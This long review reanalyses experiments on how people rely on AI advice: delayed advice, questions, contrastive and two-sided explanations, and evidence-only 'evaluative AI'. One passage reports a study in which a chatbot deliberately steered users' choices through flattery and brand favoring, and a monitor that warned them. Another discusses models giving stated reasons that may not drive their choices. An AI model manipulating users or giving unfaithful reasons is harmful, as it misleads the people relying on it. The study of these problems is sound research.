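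Some evidence favors having people answer before they see the algorithm's answer. Agudo and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people estimated the chance that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. People who gave estimates both before and after seeing the algorithm's estimate were more accurate than people who saw it first or never saw it. Agudo and colleagues also cite the meal experiment as support, but that experiment gives no separate result for answering first.

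### Advice on request and advice after a disagreement

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) ran three preregistered experiments in which people decided whether two photos showed the same person, with advice from a real AI. The AI, based on the openly available face-recognition model Facenet, was right on 92.5% of the pairs. The researchers conclude that delaying its advice can reduce overreliance but makes people reject more correct advice.

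The first experiment fits that summary. Eighty people saw the AI's verdict alongside half of the pairs and had to press a key to see it for the rest, which they did only 27% of the time. Having to press the key lowered the odds of a correct decision by 13% when the AI was right (p = 0.049). The odds were about 40% higher when the AI was wrong, but that could have been chance. In the fitted model, the chance of a correct decision for a typical person and pair fell from roughly 95.6% to 94.9% when the AI was right and rose from 70% to 77% when it was wrong. At those rates, the losses and gains would cancel out if the AI were right about 91% of the time, which is very close to its actual accuracy. Overall performance did not change detectably.

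People who asked for the verdict tended to follow it, whether or not it was right. They probably asked when they were unsure, and someone who is unsure finds it hard to reject advice. Asking to see advice therefore does not guarantee that a person will examine it.

In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's verdict. For half of the face pairs they also saw its similarity score, a percentage showing how alike the two faces were. For the other half they had to ask for the score. They asked on 13% of those pairs and followed the AI less often when they did. Kokje and colleagues think people asked because they already doubted the verdict. Having to ask for the score made no significant difference to accuracy.

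In the third experiment, 86 people decided alone and saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted them, after which they could change their minds. For comparison, they also judged some pairs with the verdict in view from the start. The paper reports less overreliance and less underreliance with the delayed verdict, but it counts overreliance only where people saw the AI's advice. When someone's first answer matched a wrong AI prediction, no advice appeared and the mistake stood. Counting every pair gives a different picture:

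| | Verdict shown from the start | Verdict shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: final decision agreed with it | 94% | 96% |
| AI wrong: final decision agreed with it | 28% | 38% |
| All pairs: final decision correct | 92.3% | 93.2% |

Delaying the verdict made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, which is the opposite of what a forcing function should do. When the AI was wrong, people's first, unaided answers already agreed with it 26% of the time, so showing the verdict from the start added little harm. A notice of disagreement did more harm, because people then gave up a correct answer in 16% of these cases. When the AI was right, the notice helped, because people corrected 59% of their mistakes.

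A notice of disagreement therefore works as a second opinion. It helps most when the AI is very accurate and, on these figures, has a net benefit only if the AI is right more than about 85% of the time. The overall gain of 0.9 points was not statistically significant. The figures for wrong advice are the least certain because each person saw only three wrong predictions per condition.

### Partial explanations and questions

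Partial explanations give the advice at the usual time but withhold some of its content. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) tested them in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*. According to a summary in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), showing part of the AI's solution reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with showing no explanation, but showing the complete solution worked better.

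This result is hard to reconcile with the idea behind partial explanations, which is that people benefit from having to fill in the gaps. If the extra thinking were what helped, the partial solution should have worked better than the complete one. A complete solution is easier to check, so the result fits the view that people check answers when doing so takes little effort.

In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) tested an AI that framed its explanations as questions. According to a summary by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, people judged the logic of claims more accurately with these questions than with ordinary explanations or no feedback. This finding is more useful than a fall in overreliance alone. But a question built from the AI's assessment directs attention to whatever the AI has picked out, so if the AI has missed the flaw, the question may lead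 people away from it.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested a system that monitors a chatbot conversation and warns the user about manipulation, such as flattery or favoring a particular brand. One version also required the user to write a response to the warning. In the experiment, 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer some of their choices. They followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations without warnings, 53.7% with warnings that appeared at the moment of manipulation, and 63.0% when the warning also required a written response. The 63.0% rate was not significantly different from either of the other two.

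There is no sign that the written response helped, though with about 30 people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. These rates also cover only the manipulative recommendations, so people who grew wary of all the chatbot's recommendations would have looked just as well protected.

Questions that a chatbot asks before answering can make people less careful with the answer. Many chatbots now ask about a user's preferences first, which also delays the answer and makes the user think. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock. Each task had fixed requirements, and two of the three answers each person received violated a requirement. Half of the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. They then spent less time reviewing the answers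 than the other half, asked for fewer changes and accepted more answers unchanged, including wrong ones.

People were more likely to miss an error on a subject that the assistant had asked them about. For the smart lock, for example, the assistant could ask whether the user wanted to install it or have someone else do it, then respect that choice but miss the one-week deadline for installation. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering questions makes people feel that the assistant has understood them. The assistant's answers did fit their preferences better, though, so part of the extra acceptance may have been reasonable. A question used as a forcing function therefore has to make people think about whether the assistant's answer is right.

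### Questions about an AI's plan

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) applied forcing earlier, when the user reviews the AI's plan for a piece of writing. An AI system wrote a plan and a draft, and people had to answer short questions about the plan before they could review the draft. In one version, they had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions. In another, they had to say how the result would change if a key step were different. A third version included both kinds of question, and a control group went straight to the draft.

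Among 214 participants, the questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Asking both kinds of question worked no better than asking about assumptions alone, and may have worked worse. This counts against the idea that more thinking means better judgment. The two kinds of question exercise different skills, and a second set may use up attention that people need for the draft.

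People found the what-if questions more helpful, although the results did not favor them. Ratings were also a poor guide to what worked in the meal experiment. A company that chose between forcing designs by asking its users could easily pick the wrong one.

None of the four research questions that Ghosh and colleagues set out concerns the rejection of good drafts. A reader who has just listed a plan's assumptions may find fault with any draft, so lower overreliance is only half of what the test requires. (Ghosh and colleagues also say that the meal experiment made people consider why a suggestion might be wrong. None of its three forcing designs did that.)

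### Decisions about violence risk

Forcing has also failed in medicine, the field it came from. Vejandla, Ray and colleagues (2026) tested three forcing designs with 373 participants in a study of AI-assisted decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that none of the designs reduced the influence of biased AI recommendations, and that the failure was most marked among people with a low need for cognition. This gives some support to the worry that forcing benefits people unequally.

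This result may differ from the meal experiment's because the AI made a different kind of error. In the meal experiment, people could find the mistake by looking at the photo again. But a biased recommendation about one patient can look entirely reasonable, and thinking harder about that case would not reveal the bias, which may become visible only when someone compares many patients.

Changing the form of the advice worked better in a related experiment. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to call for medical help or the police in a mental health crisis. Without AI advice, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the AI gave a descriptive flag instead of a recommendation,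 people kept to their original, unbiased decisions. However, descriptive flags may also have little influence when they are correct, so people could lose some of the benefit of good advice.

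## Explaining why the AI chose this option rather than another

A *contrastive explanation* explains why the AI chose one option rather than a named alternative. It changes what people read, unlike a forcing function, which changes what they do before they accept an answer.

In 1990 the philosopher Peter Lipton analysed such explanations as answers to the question "Why P rather than Q?" P is the *fact*, or what happened, and Q is the *foil*, or what did not. With AI advice, the fact is the AI's choice and the foil is the alternative the person had in mind. A reason can explain why the fact occurred rather than one foil, but not why it occurred rather than another. In an example from *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey by Tim Miller, Elizabeth opens a door because she is hot. That explains why she opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it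 rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot was just as good a reason to do that.

Contrastive explanations are short because they leave out whatever the AI's choice and the alternative have in common. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) describes a software agent that fetches its own staff card to get coffee from an office kitchen. The full explanation of that step has six parts, including the agent's preference for kitchen coffee over coffee from a shop. If someone asks why it fetched its own card rather than a colleague's, the answer has only two parts: the agent has a card, and it prefers to use its own. But if the agent's mistake was going to the kitchen, the user won't find it in the shorter explanation, which only compares the two cards.

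A two-sided explanation gives arguments for and against the same answer. A contrastive explanation compares the AI's answer with an alternative, called the foil, and argues for the AI's answer. Some papers use "contrastive" for both types. For example, *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) uses a prompt headed "Contrastive Learning" to have a language model produce both foils and counterarguments. The two types are similar on a true-or-false question, where the only foil for "true" is "false", but a contrastive explanation still makes no real case for the foil.

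### How a system predicts the reader's alternative

An AI system usually doesn't know which alternative a reader has in mind. Many systems compare the AI's choice with its second choice, but people may be considering something else. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) built a system that predicts what people would choose. (Buçinca also led the meal experiment.) The task was to pick the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. The system worked in four steps.

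The AI chooses the exercise with the highest score. A formula scores each exercise on seven features: whether it is too hard for the person, whether it is too easy, whether it serves each of three possible goals, and whether it suits each of two preferences (indoors or outdoors, alone or in a group). The formula multiplies each feature's match by a weight based on a kinesiology expert's judgments, then adds the results.

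The foil is the exercise that a second model scores highest, apart from the AI's choice. This model uses the same formula as the first, but its weights are fitted to 100 choices that 20 ordinary people made when picking exercises without help.

**The differences.** For each feature, the system calculates

advantage = expert weight × (match of the AI's choice − match of the foil)

A positive result favors the AI's choice and a negative one favors the foil. The system drops any feature with a result of zero.

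GPT-4 turns these differences into text. It is instructed to acknowledge the foil's advantages in the first sentence, then give a bullet point for each feature on which the AI's choice is better.

One of the fictional people is Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who is not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she likes exercising indoors and in groups. The AI suggests pilates, and the predicted human choice is resistance training. The reader first sees that many people would choose resistance training, then reads that it may build muscle better but that pilates does more for flexibility, which is the explanation's only bullet point. The one-sided version leaves out resistance training and lists everything about pilates that suits Natalie, including its low intensity and indoor group classes.

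### The exercise experiment

Buçinca and colleagues recruited 800 American adults online and kept 628 for the analysis. Each person answered 5 questions alone, then 14 in one of five conditions, then another 5 alone to test what they had learned. The researchers simulated the AI so that it was right on 10 of the 14 questions.

One group had no AI, and another saw the AI's suggestion with a one-sided explanation. Two groups saw contrastive explanations, one with the predicted foil and the other with a random foil. The last group chose an exercise first and then read why the AI's suggestion was better than their choice. If their choice matched the AI's suggestion, they got a one-sided explanation.

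| | Correct during the 14 questions | Correct afterwards, alone | Accepted correct AI answers | Accepted wrong AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 31% | 32% | – | – |
| One-sided explanation | 58% | 39% | 75% | 58% |
| Contrastive, predicted foil | 56% | 47% | 73% | 58% |
| Contrastive, random foil | 54% | 41% | 70% | 54% |
| Contrastive, after own choice | 57% | 43% | not reported | 59% |

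The benefit was in learning. People who had read contrastive explanations with predicted foils scored 8 percentage points higher on the final questions than those who had read one-sided explanations (p = 0.02). That is less than half a question out of five, measured minutes after the training. People who know more about a task may also catch more of an AI's mistakes, but the final questions could not test this because they came without AI advice.

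The comparison with the no-AI group probably overstates the benefit of AI help. The researchers excluded people who scored below 20% from the groups that had AI help but not from the group without it, where scores that low would have been common. This exclusion matters less when comparing one kind of explanation with another.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that contrastive explanations work better for people high in *actively open-minded thinking*, a tendency to weigh new evidence against one's own beliefs. With predicted foils, the half of participants higher in this trait scored 52% on the final questions, and the lower half scored 42%. With one-sided explanations, the scores were 40% and 38%. The advantage of contrastive over one-sided explanations was 12 points in the higher half and 4 in the lower half, but each score has a standard error of about 3 points, so this difference may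 be due to chance. Need for cognition, which may affect who benefits from forcing, made no significant difference here.

### When the AI was wrong

Contrastive explanations with predicted foils did not reduce overreliance. People accepted 58% of wrong suggestions, the same as with one-sided explanations, and accepted slightly fewer correct ones. Random foils lowered acceptance of wrong suggestions by 4 points and of correct ones by 5, which looks more like general caution than better judgment. The acceptance rates give a d′ between 0.4 and 0.5 for all three kinds of explanation, so people were about equally good at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones. Each person saw only four wrong suggestions, so the experiment could have missed a small effect in either direction.

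People reported more autonomy with contrastive explanations, which showed them both options, than with one-sided ones, and about as much as people who had no AI. But they followed just as many wrong suggestions as with one-sided explanations when the alternative to the AI's choice was a predicted one.

The way the AI's mistakes were designed may partly explain this result. When the AI was meant to be wrong, it suggested the most likely human mistake and compared it with a foil, the second most likely mistake. For Natalie, it would have suggested resistance training and compared it with another poor choice. The reader would have learned why resistance training was the better of the two, but nothing about pilates.

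Naming a foil also made people more likely to choose it. When the AI was wrong, 17% of answers matched the predicted foil, compared with 8% in the one-sided group, where people had not seen it. The other five exercises, including the right one, received 25% of answers, compared with 35% in the one-sided group. The overall scores imply that people chose the right exercise about 14% of the time with predicted foils and 16% with one-sided explanations, a difference that could be due to rounding. People with no AI chose it 29% of the time.

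Buçinca and colleagues suspect that contrastive explanations would help more if the foil were better than the AI's suggestion. That is plausible because the reader would at least see the right answer, although the explanation would still give reasons for rejecting it.

People without AI were right on 29% of these questions, so a fair number of people in the group that chose first must have started with the right answer and then read why the AI's wrong one was better. The group still accepted 59% of wrong suggestions. The researchers suggest that the explanations were more persuasive because they directly addressed each person's own choice, which may have cancelled out the benefit of choosing first.

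The experiment cannot confirm this, because no group chose first and then read only one-sided explanations. The AI's mistakes were deliberately ones that people tend to make, so the 59% must also include people who started with the same wrong answer as the AI and were not persuaded into it by a contrastive explanation.

Contrastive explanations may still be too persuasive. A reader who is thinking of resistance training has an objection to pilates, which may lead them to check the AI's answer. A contrastive explanation addresses that objection before the reader acts on it. It can also seem more balanced than it is by first conceding a point to the alternative.

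Explanations can also mislead without containing anything false. In the experiment, GPT-4 occasionally mixed up indoor and outdoor preferences, but its claims were otherwise accurate, even when the suggestion was wrong. The system calculated the differences with the expert's weights, while the wrong suggestions came from the model of ordinary people. The explanations therefore gave plausible reasons for choices that the expert's weights would not have produced, and readers could not see where the AI had gone wrong.

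Two other studies suggest that contrastive explanations are persuasive, but neither shows what they do to overreliance:

- Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, had 45 people choose insulin doses with the help of advice that was wrong a third of the time. One type of explanation named the conditions under which the advice would have been different, and another showed a similar past case for each of the two possible doses. People followed the advice more often with either type than with no explanation, but did not make significantly more correct decisions. The researchers counted following right and wrong advice together, and no group saw a one-sided explanation, so any explanation might have had the same effect.
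- In an experiment with 104 people, Winikoff found that contrastive explanations of what a pancake-making robot and a rescue drone had done produced more trust than full explanations. In two of six scenarios, people were also more confident that the system had acted correctly. Both systems were trustworthy, so the study does not show what the extra trust would do when a system makes a mistake.

### When the predicted alternative is not the reader's

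In a well-known story, someone asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and he answers, "Because that's where the money is." (Sutton denied saying this in his autobiography.) *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) uses the story to show what happens when an explanation has the wrong foil. The answer explains why Sutton robs banks rather than other places, but the questioner wants to know why he robs anything.

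An explanation also leaves the reader's question unanswered if the AI wrongly predicts the foil, the alternative the reader has in mind. In one of Winikoff's scenarios, a robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation compared this with flipping it by throwing it. The explanation left out that the pancake was ready to flip, because both methods required this. People preferred the full explanation in this scenario, and Winikoff suspects that they had never considered throwing the pancake.

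The random foils in the exercise experiment give some idea of how much a bad prediction matters. People who saw them scored 41% on the final questions, compared with 47% for people who saw predicted foils, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Even a random exercise from the list usually suited the fictional person in some way, but a random medical treatment would often be absurd and would waste a doctor's time.

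The predicted foils must often have been wrong too. When the researchers tested their model of ordinary people on pairs of exercises, it correctly predicted which one a person preferred 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model fitted to each user might do better. But if matching the user's own alternative were the main benefit, the group that chose first should have learned the most, because the system had their actual choices. They scored 43% afterwards, no better than the group with predicted foils.

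A person's unaided choice may also be the wrong thing to predict. Besch and Gerstenberg used 15 short scenarios to study how 200 people infer which alternative a questioner has in mind. What people thought could have happened instead, once they knew the outcome, predicted these inferences better (a correlation of 0.82) than what they had expected beforehand (0.58). If AI advice works in the same way, seeing the AI's answer may change which alternative a reader wants explained. Language models are not reliable at inferring the intended alternative either. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from 2025, agreed with people's most common choice in 10 of the 15 scenarios, where guessing among the three options would give 5.

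Winikoff recommends stating the foil (the alternative to the AI's choice) explicitly, as do Besch and Gerstenberg. A chatbot user can do this by asking "Why not B?" Requiring everyone to choose first also reveals the foil, but people in the exercise experiment felt less competent and less free when the AI critiqued their choice than when they saw the comparison before choosing.

Asking "Why not B?" tells the chatbot which alternative to address, but the reason it gives may have had nothing to do with its choice. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) describes a way to check. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, said it had ruled out one option, *The Hole in the Wall*, because the option's profile did not mention the director's death. The test is to add the missing fact, ask again and see whether the choice changes more often than it does after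 adding an irrelevant sentence of about the same length. If it does not, the stated reason probably played no part in the choice. A model that passes could still have chosen the wrong answer, since the test only checks whether the reason affected the choice.

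## Showing arguments for and against the answer

A two-sided explanation argues both for and against the same answer, and the reader has to decide which case is stronger.

### How a model writes both sides

The simplest method is to prompt a language model twice, once for each side. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, a claim and ten Wikipedia passages. One prompt asked for a short paragraph on why the claim was true, and the other asked for one on why it was false. Readers saw the two paragraphs side by side. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* used a single prompt, which gave DeepSeek V3, a 2024 model, a question and an AI's answer and asked for up to 250 words on why the answer might be correct and up to 250 on why it might not.

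A model prompted to argue for and against an answer will produce a case against it whether the answer is right or wrong, so readers can't judge the answer by whether a counterargument exists. Showing both sides can help only if the arguments for the wrong side look weaker to readers.

Showing arguments for and against an answer sometimes helps readers reject the wrong side, because it contains mistakes they can spot without knowing the subject. One true claim in the experiment by Si and colleagues was that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons. To argue that the claim was false, GPT-3.5 counted proposals for future missions as visits and treated Neptune's 14 moons as contradicting "more than 13".

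The model may also fail to argue the side it was given. One false claim was about "the only verified original sled" from the film *Citizen Kane*. GPT-3.5's supporting paragraph called the claim true while acknowledging that there was more than one sled, and readers noticed the contradiction. In several cases, the model called a claim true in the paragraph meant to refute it. Readers compared the strength of the two sides in 42% of the explanations they gave for their decisions, and in 27% they said that both sides had pointed to the same answer.

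Both clues depend on the model arguing badly for the wrong side, but GPT-3.5 could also argue well for it. Another false claim was that Joe Torre, a former manager of the New York Yankees, ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager, when he ranked fifth. The supporting paragraph ranked him third, the refuting paragraph ranked him fifth, and both cited Wikipedia. Readers could see which fact was in dispute but had no way to settle it, and some chose wrongly. A stronger model would probably make fewer of the mistakes that showed which side was wrong, though it might also argue the right side better.

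If an answer is correct, there are few honest arguments against it. One exam problem was to evaluate an integral, and the AI correctly answered π²/4 − 2. DeepSeek V3 argued against this answer by listing mistakes that someone could make, such as getting −1 instead of 1 in one step, which would give π²/4 + 2. Nobody had made these mistakes. Readers who can follow the calculus may notice this, but to anyone else the list gives reasons to doubt the answer.

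### The fact-checking experiment

Si and colleagues recruited 16 people for each of five conditions. Each person judged 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to verify, and half of the claims were true. The verdicts in GPT-3.5's one-sided explanations were right for 78% of the claims.

The published figures show how often people judged the claims correctly. Since a claim is either true or false, someone who judges it correctly agrees with the AI when the AI is right and disagrees when it is wrong. The figures therefore convert into rates of agreement, and into d′, the measure of how well people tell correct answers from wrong ones:

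| What people saw | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 51% | 0.25 |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 65% | 0.74 |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 44% | 0.76 |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 46% | 0.91 |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 57% | 0.95 |

Two-sided explanations lowered agreement with the AI by 21 points when it was wrong and 14 points when it was right, compared with one-sided explanations. Both changes were statistically significant. But d′ hardly changed, so people seem to have become harder to convince without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

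The break-even accuracy, at which two-sided explanations would prevent as many errors as they cause, is 21 / (21 + 14), or 60%. At GPT-3.5's accuracy of 78%, they would prevent about 5 errors per 100 claims and cause about 11. With only 16 people per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of half a unit in d′. The conclusion that break-even accuracy is below GPT-3.5's accuracy is a little safer, because moving both effects by one standard error in favor of two-sided explanations raises the break-even figure to only 76%.

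People who got two-sided explanations never saw the AI's verdict, so their "agreement" means only that they reached the same conclusion. The experiment both added a second argument and removed the verdict. Because people can't defer to a verdict they can't see, removing it could have lowered agreement with right and wrong verdicts alike, even if the arguments had been useless. No group saw both sides together with a verdict, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

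The people who read the ten passages also saw no verdict, so they are a fairer comparison for the people who read two-sided explanations. The passage readers did about as well when the AI was wrong and somewhat better when it was right, but Si and colleagues found no significant advantage for either group. GPT-3.5 had written its arguments from the same passages, so the arguments added no detectable benefit beyond the passages.

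Passages are slow to read, however. People took 2.5 minutes per claim with passages, 1.0 minute with a one-sided explanation, and 2.7 minutes with both. Adding passages to a one-sided explanation appears to pass the test, since agreement with wrong verdicts fell by 8 points and agreement with right ones stayed at 87%. But the fall could be due to chance (p = 0.15), and people took 1.7 minutes longer per claim.

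For 18.5% of the claims, the search for passages had missed at least one sentence needed to check the claim. GPT-3.5 was right on 80% of the claims with complete evidence and 68% of the others, and people also did worse when evidence was missing. When the AI was wrong, people with passages judged only 54% of claims correctly, compared with 49% for people who saw only the claim, possibly because the passages left them missing the same facts as the AI. People with passages were also more confident than people with either kind of explanation, even in their wrong judgments.

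One-sided explanations can also contain contradictions that reveal their errors. For example, GPT-3.5 labeled as false the true claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but its explanation gave his place of death as Osterville, Massachusetts, and his burial place as a cemetery in the Bronx. Among people who recognized that a one-sided explanation was wrong, contradictions like this were the most common reason, at 41%. People therefore don't need a second argument to catch this kind of mistake.

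### The exam experiment

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, all participants saw the AI's answer, so the comparison between one-sided and two-sided explanations is cleaner. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, and the problems came from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants were high-school graduates who had studied maths, physics and chemistry but would struggle to solve the problems themselves. They earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether the AI was right.

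One group saw only the answer. The others also saw a one-sided explanation, a two-sided explanation, the model's full reasoning trace or a summary of that trace. The acceptance rates below are the published ones, and the d′ values follow from them:

| What people saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
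| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |

People judged the AI correctly 60.4% of the time whether they saw two-sided explanations or reasoning traces. Their d′, which measures how well they told correct answers from wrong ones, was slightly higher with traces, and every kind of explanation raised it above its level with the answer alone. These figures do not support the researchers' conclusion that only two-sided explanations really improved this ability.

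Two-sided explanations, summaries and, by a very small margin, full traces all made people accept more correct answers and reject more wrong ones than the answer alone did, although the paper says that only two-sided explanations did both. Two-sided explanations stood out because people who saw them accepted fewer wrong answers than any other group did.

Two-sided explanations help if the AI is often wrong. Compared with one-sided explanations, they lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 11.1 points and of correct ones by 6.3, so they improve judgments overall only if the AI is right less than 64% of the time. This break-even accuracy is close to the 60% from the fact-checking experiment, despite the different model and task. Compared with traces, two-sided explanations lowered acceptance of wrong and correct answers almost equally, and the break-even accuracy is 49%. If the AI were right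 80% of the time and the acceptance rates stayed the same, people would make about 65 good judgments per 100 with two-sided explanations, 68 with one-sided ones and 69 with traces, compared with 80 if they accepted every answer unread.

These differences may be due to chance. The paper's results section gives no significance tests. With groups this small, a gap of 7 points between two acceptance rates is only about one standard error. The largest d′ difference in favor of two-sided explanations, from 0.16 to 0.54, is about one and a half standard errors, and that calculation ignores that each person made several judgments. The two-sided explanations were also up to twice as long as the one-sided ones and said the answer "might" be correct, which could have affected people by itself.

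People who saw reasoning traces told correct answers from wrong ones about as well as anyone, although the researchers call the traces persuasive but not informative. People were also asked whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how it reached its answer. When they said it had, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they said it had not, they accepted only 36% and judged 67% correctly. A confusing trace seems to have worked as a warning, because most of the answers that followed one were wrong, and this may help explain why people who saw traces did as well as the others.

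A polished explanation doesn't warn readers that the answer may be wrong. People found 83% of the one-sided explanations helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 57% of the reasoning traces, even though a different model had written the explanations afterward. They found 72% of the two-sided explanations helpful, and they judged answers more accurately when they found the two-sided explanation helpful (64% correct) than when they found it unhelpful (51%).

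What people already knew may also matter. People who thought they could solve the problem with more time judged 64% of answers correctly with a two-sided explanation, 62% with a trace and 47% with the answer alone. People who could not solve the problem at all did slightly better with a trace (59%) than with a two-sided explanation (57%). People who said they already knew the solution did worse with a two-sided explanation (62%) than with the answer alone (80%). That 62% could come from as few as 13 judgments, so it isn't strong evidence that the objections made them doubt what they knew.

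### Arguments before a conversation

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) wanted people to consider both options before the AI could persuade them to favor one. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favor information that fits what one already believes. Earlier psychology research had found that deliberately considering the opposite weakens it.

In the first of two studies, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They first answered on their own and estimated how likely they were to be correct. Half then read an AI-written argument for each option. Everyone questioned a chatbot for as long as they liked and gave a final answer. According to the paper, GPT-4 wrote the arguments and GPT-3.5 was the chatbot. The researchers had collected the AI's own answers beforehand,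 and these were right on three of each person's four questions. Participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right.

People moved towards the AI's answer during the conversation, but they moved less if they had read both arguments. The shift was measured in log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability that a person gives to the AI's answer. The average shift was 1.07 with the arguments and 1.60 without them. Someone who started at 50% and shifted by the average amount would end at about 74% with the arguments and 83% without them.

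The arguments did not detectably weaken this shift more for wrong answers than for right ones (p = 0.48), which suggests that they made people more cautious in general. In an exploratory analysis, however, people who had read the arguments gave the right answer more often when the AI was wrong (p < 0.001), and Recchia and colleagues found no comparable drop in right answers when the AI was right.

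That would pass the test, but in 20 of the 72 cases in this study where people overcame a wrong AI answer, the chatbot had supported the correct option during the conversation.

Overall, the arguments had no detectable benefit. Final accuracy was 73% with them and 69% without, but improvement over people's first answers did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.43). Always adopting the AI's answer would have given 75% accuracy.

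The arguments also made people's stated probabilities worse. Their Brier score was 0.376 with the arguments and 0.329 without them (p = 0.006). This score is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. Recchia and colleagues explain that the two groups were about equally accurate, but people who saw the arguments were less confident in an AI that was usually right.

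### When a second model disagrees

An argument against the answer might mean more if it came from a model that actually disagreed. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) tested this in *Dissenting Explanations* with 178 people and the fake hotel reviews, using two simple text classifiers instead of language models. They chose 20 reviews on which the classifiers disagreed. People saw the first classifier's verdict, usually with highlighted words as an explanation. One group also saw that another model had reached the opposite verdict, with that model's words highlighted as well.

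People who saw the second model's explanation followed fewer of the first model's wrong verdicts than people with a one-sided explanation did (p < 0.001). Overall accuracy did not change significantly. Reingold and colleagues argue that accuracy would have dropped if people had only become more inclined to disagree with the AI.

The first classifier was wrong on 8 of the 20 reviews and right on 12. If people caught more of its mistakes and their accuracy stayed the same, they must also have rejected more of its correct verdicts. For every 3 percentage points by which acceptance of wrong verdicts fell, acceptance of correct ones would have fallen by 2. An intervention with a break-even accuracy of 60% would produce this result, although the test could also have missed a small real gain in accuracy.

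Another group saw the words that counted for and against the verdict according to the first classifier alone. They followed more wrong verdicts than the group with two models (p = 0.009), so showing evidence on both sides was less effective than showing that another model disagreed. The two models disagreed on only 10% of the reviews in the full test set. In ordinary use, people would therefore see a disagreement only occasionally, whereas they would see a case against the answer every time if a language model wrote one for each answer.

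### Evidence for every option, with no recommendation

A more radical proposal is for AI systems to stop recommending answers. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, describes two imaginary friends, both good judges of difficult decisions. Bluster always says what to do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what the other person is considering, then gives evidence for and against it, and does the same for any other option they bring up. Current systems behave like Bluster. Miller calls the alternative *evaluative AI*, in which the system gives evidence for and against each option and the person chooses which options to examine.

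Miller mainly argues that a recommendation makes people fixate on one option. They either look for reasons to accept it or dismiss it, and either way they neglect the other options. Skilled decision-makers tend to use intuition to narrow the options down to a few, then look for evidence for and against each, and a system could support them at that stage. Miller proposes this for rare decisions with fairly high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. When Miller described the two friends in a talk, only three of more than a hundred listeners preferred Bluster. But people's preferences may be a poor guide to what works, as with forcing designs.

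Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, carried out the first controlled test. They asked 302 people to judge whether houses in Ames, Iowa, had sold for a low, medium or high price. People saw six features of each house, such as its age and location, and a chart of what each feature implied. The chart used a quantity called the *weight of evidence*:

weight = log(how common the feature is among houses in this price range / how common it is among all other houses)

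Suppose 60% of high-priced houses have a fireplace, compared with 20% of the rest. A fireplace then has a weight of log 3, or about 1.1, in favor of a high price. If the percentages were reversed, the weight would be −1.1 and the fireplace would count against a high price. The AI predicted whichever price range had the highest total weight.

One group saw this prediction and the evidence on that price range, including any evidence against it. A second group saw the same evidence but wasn't told the prediction or which price range the evidence was about. The third group, which tested evaluative AI, saw the evidence on all three price ranges and no prediction. The AI was right on 6 of the 12 houses.

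| What people saw | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and evidence on it | 82% | 74% | 0.28 |
| Evidence on the hidden prediction | 59% | 54% | 0.12 |
| Evidence on all three options | 76% | 53% | 0.61 |

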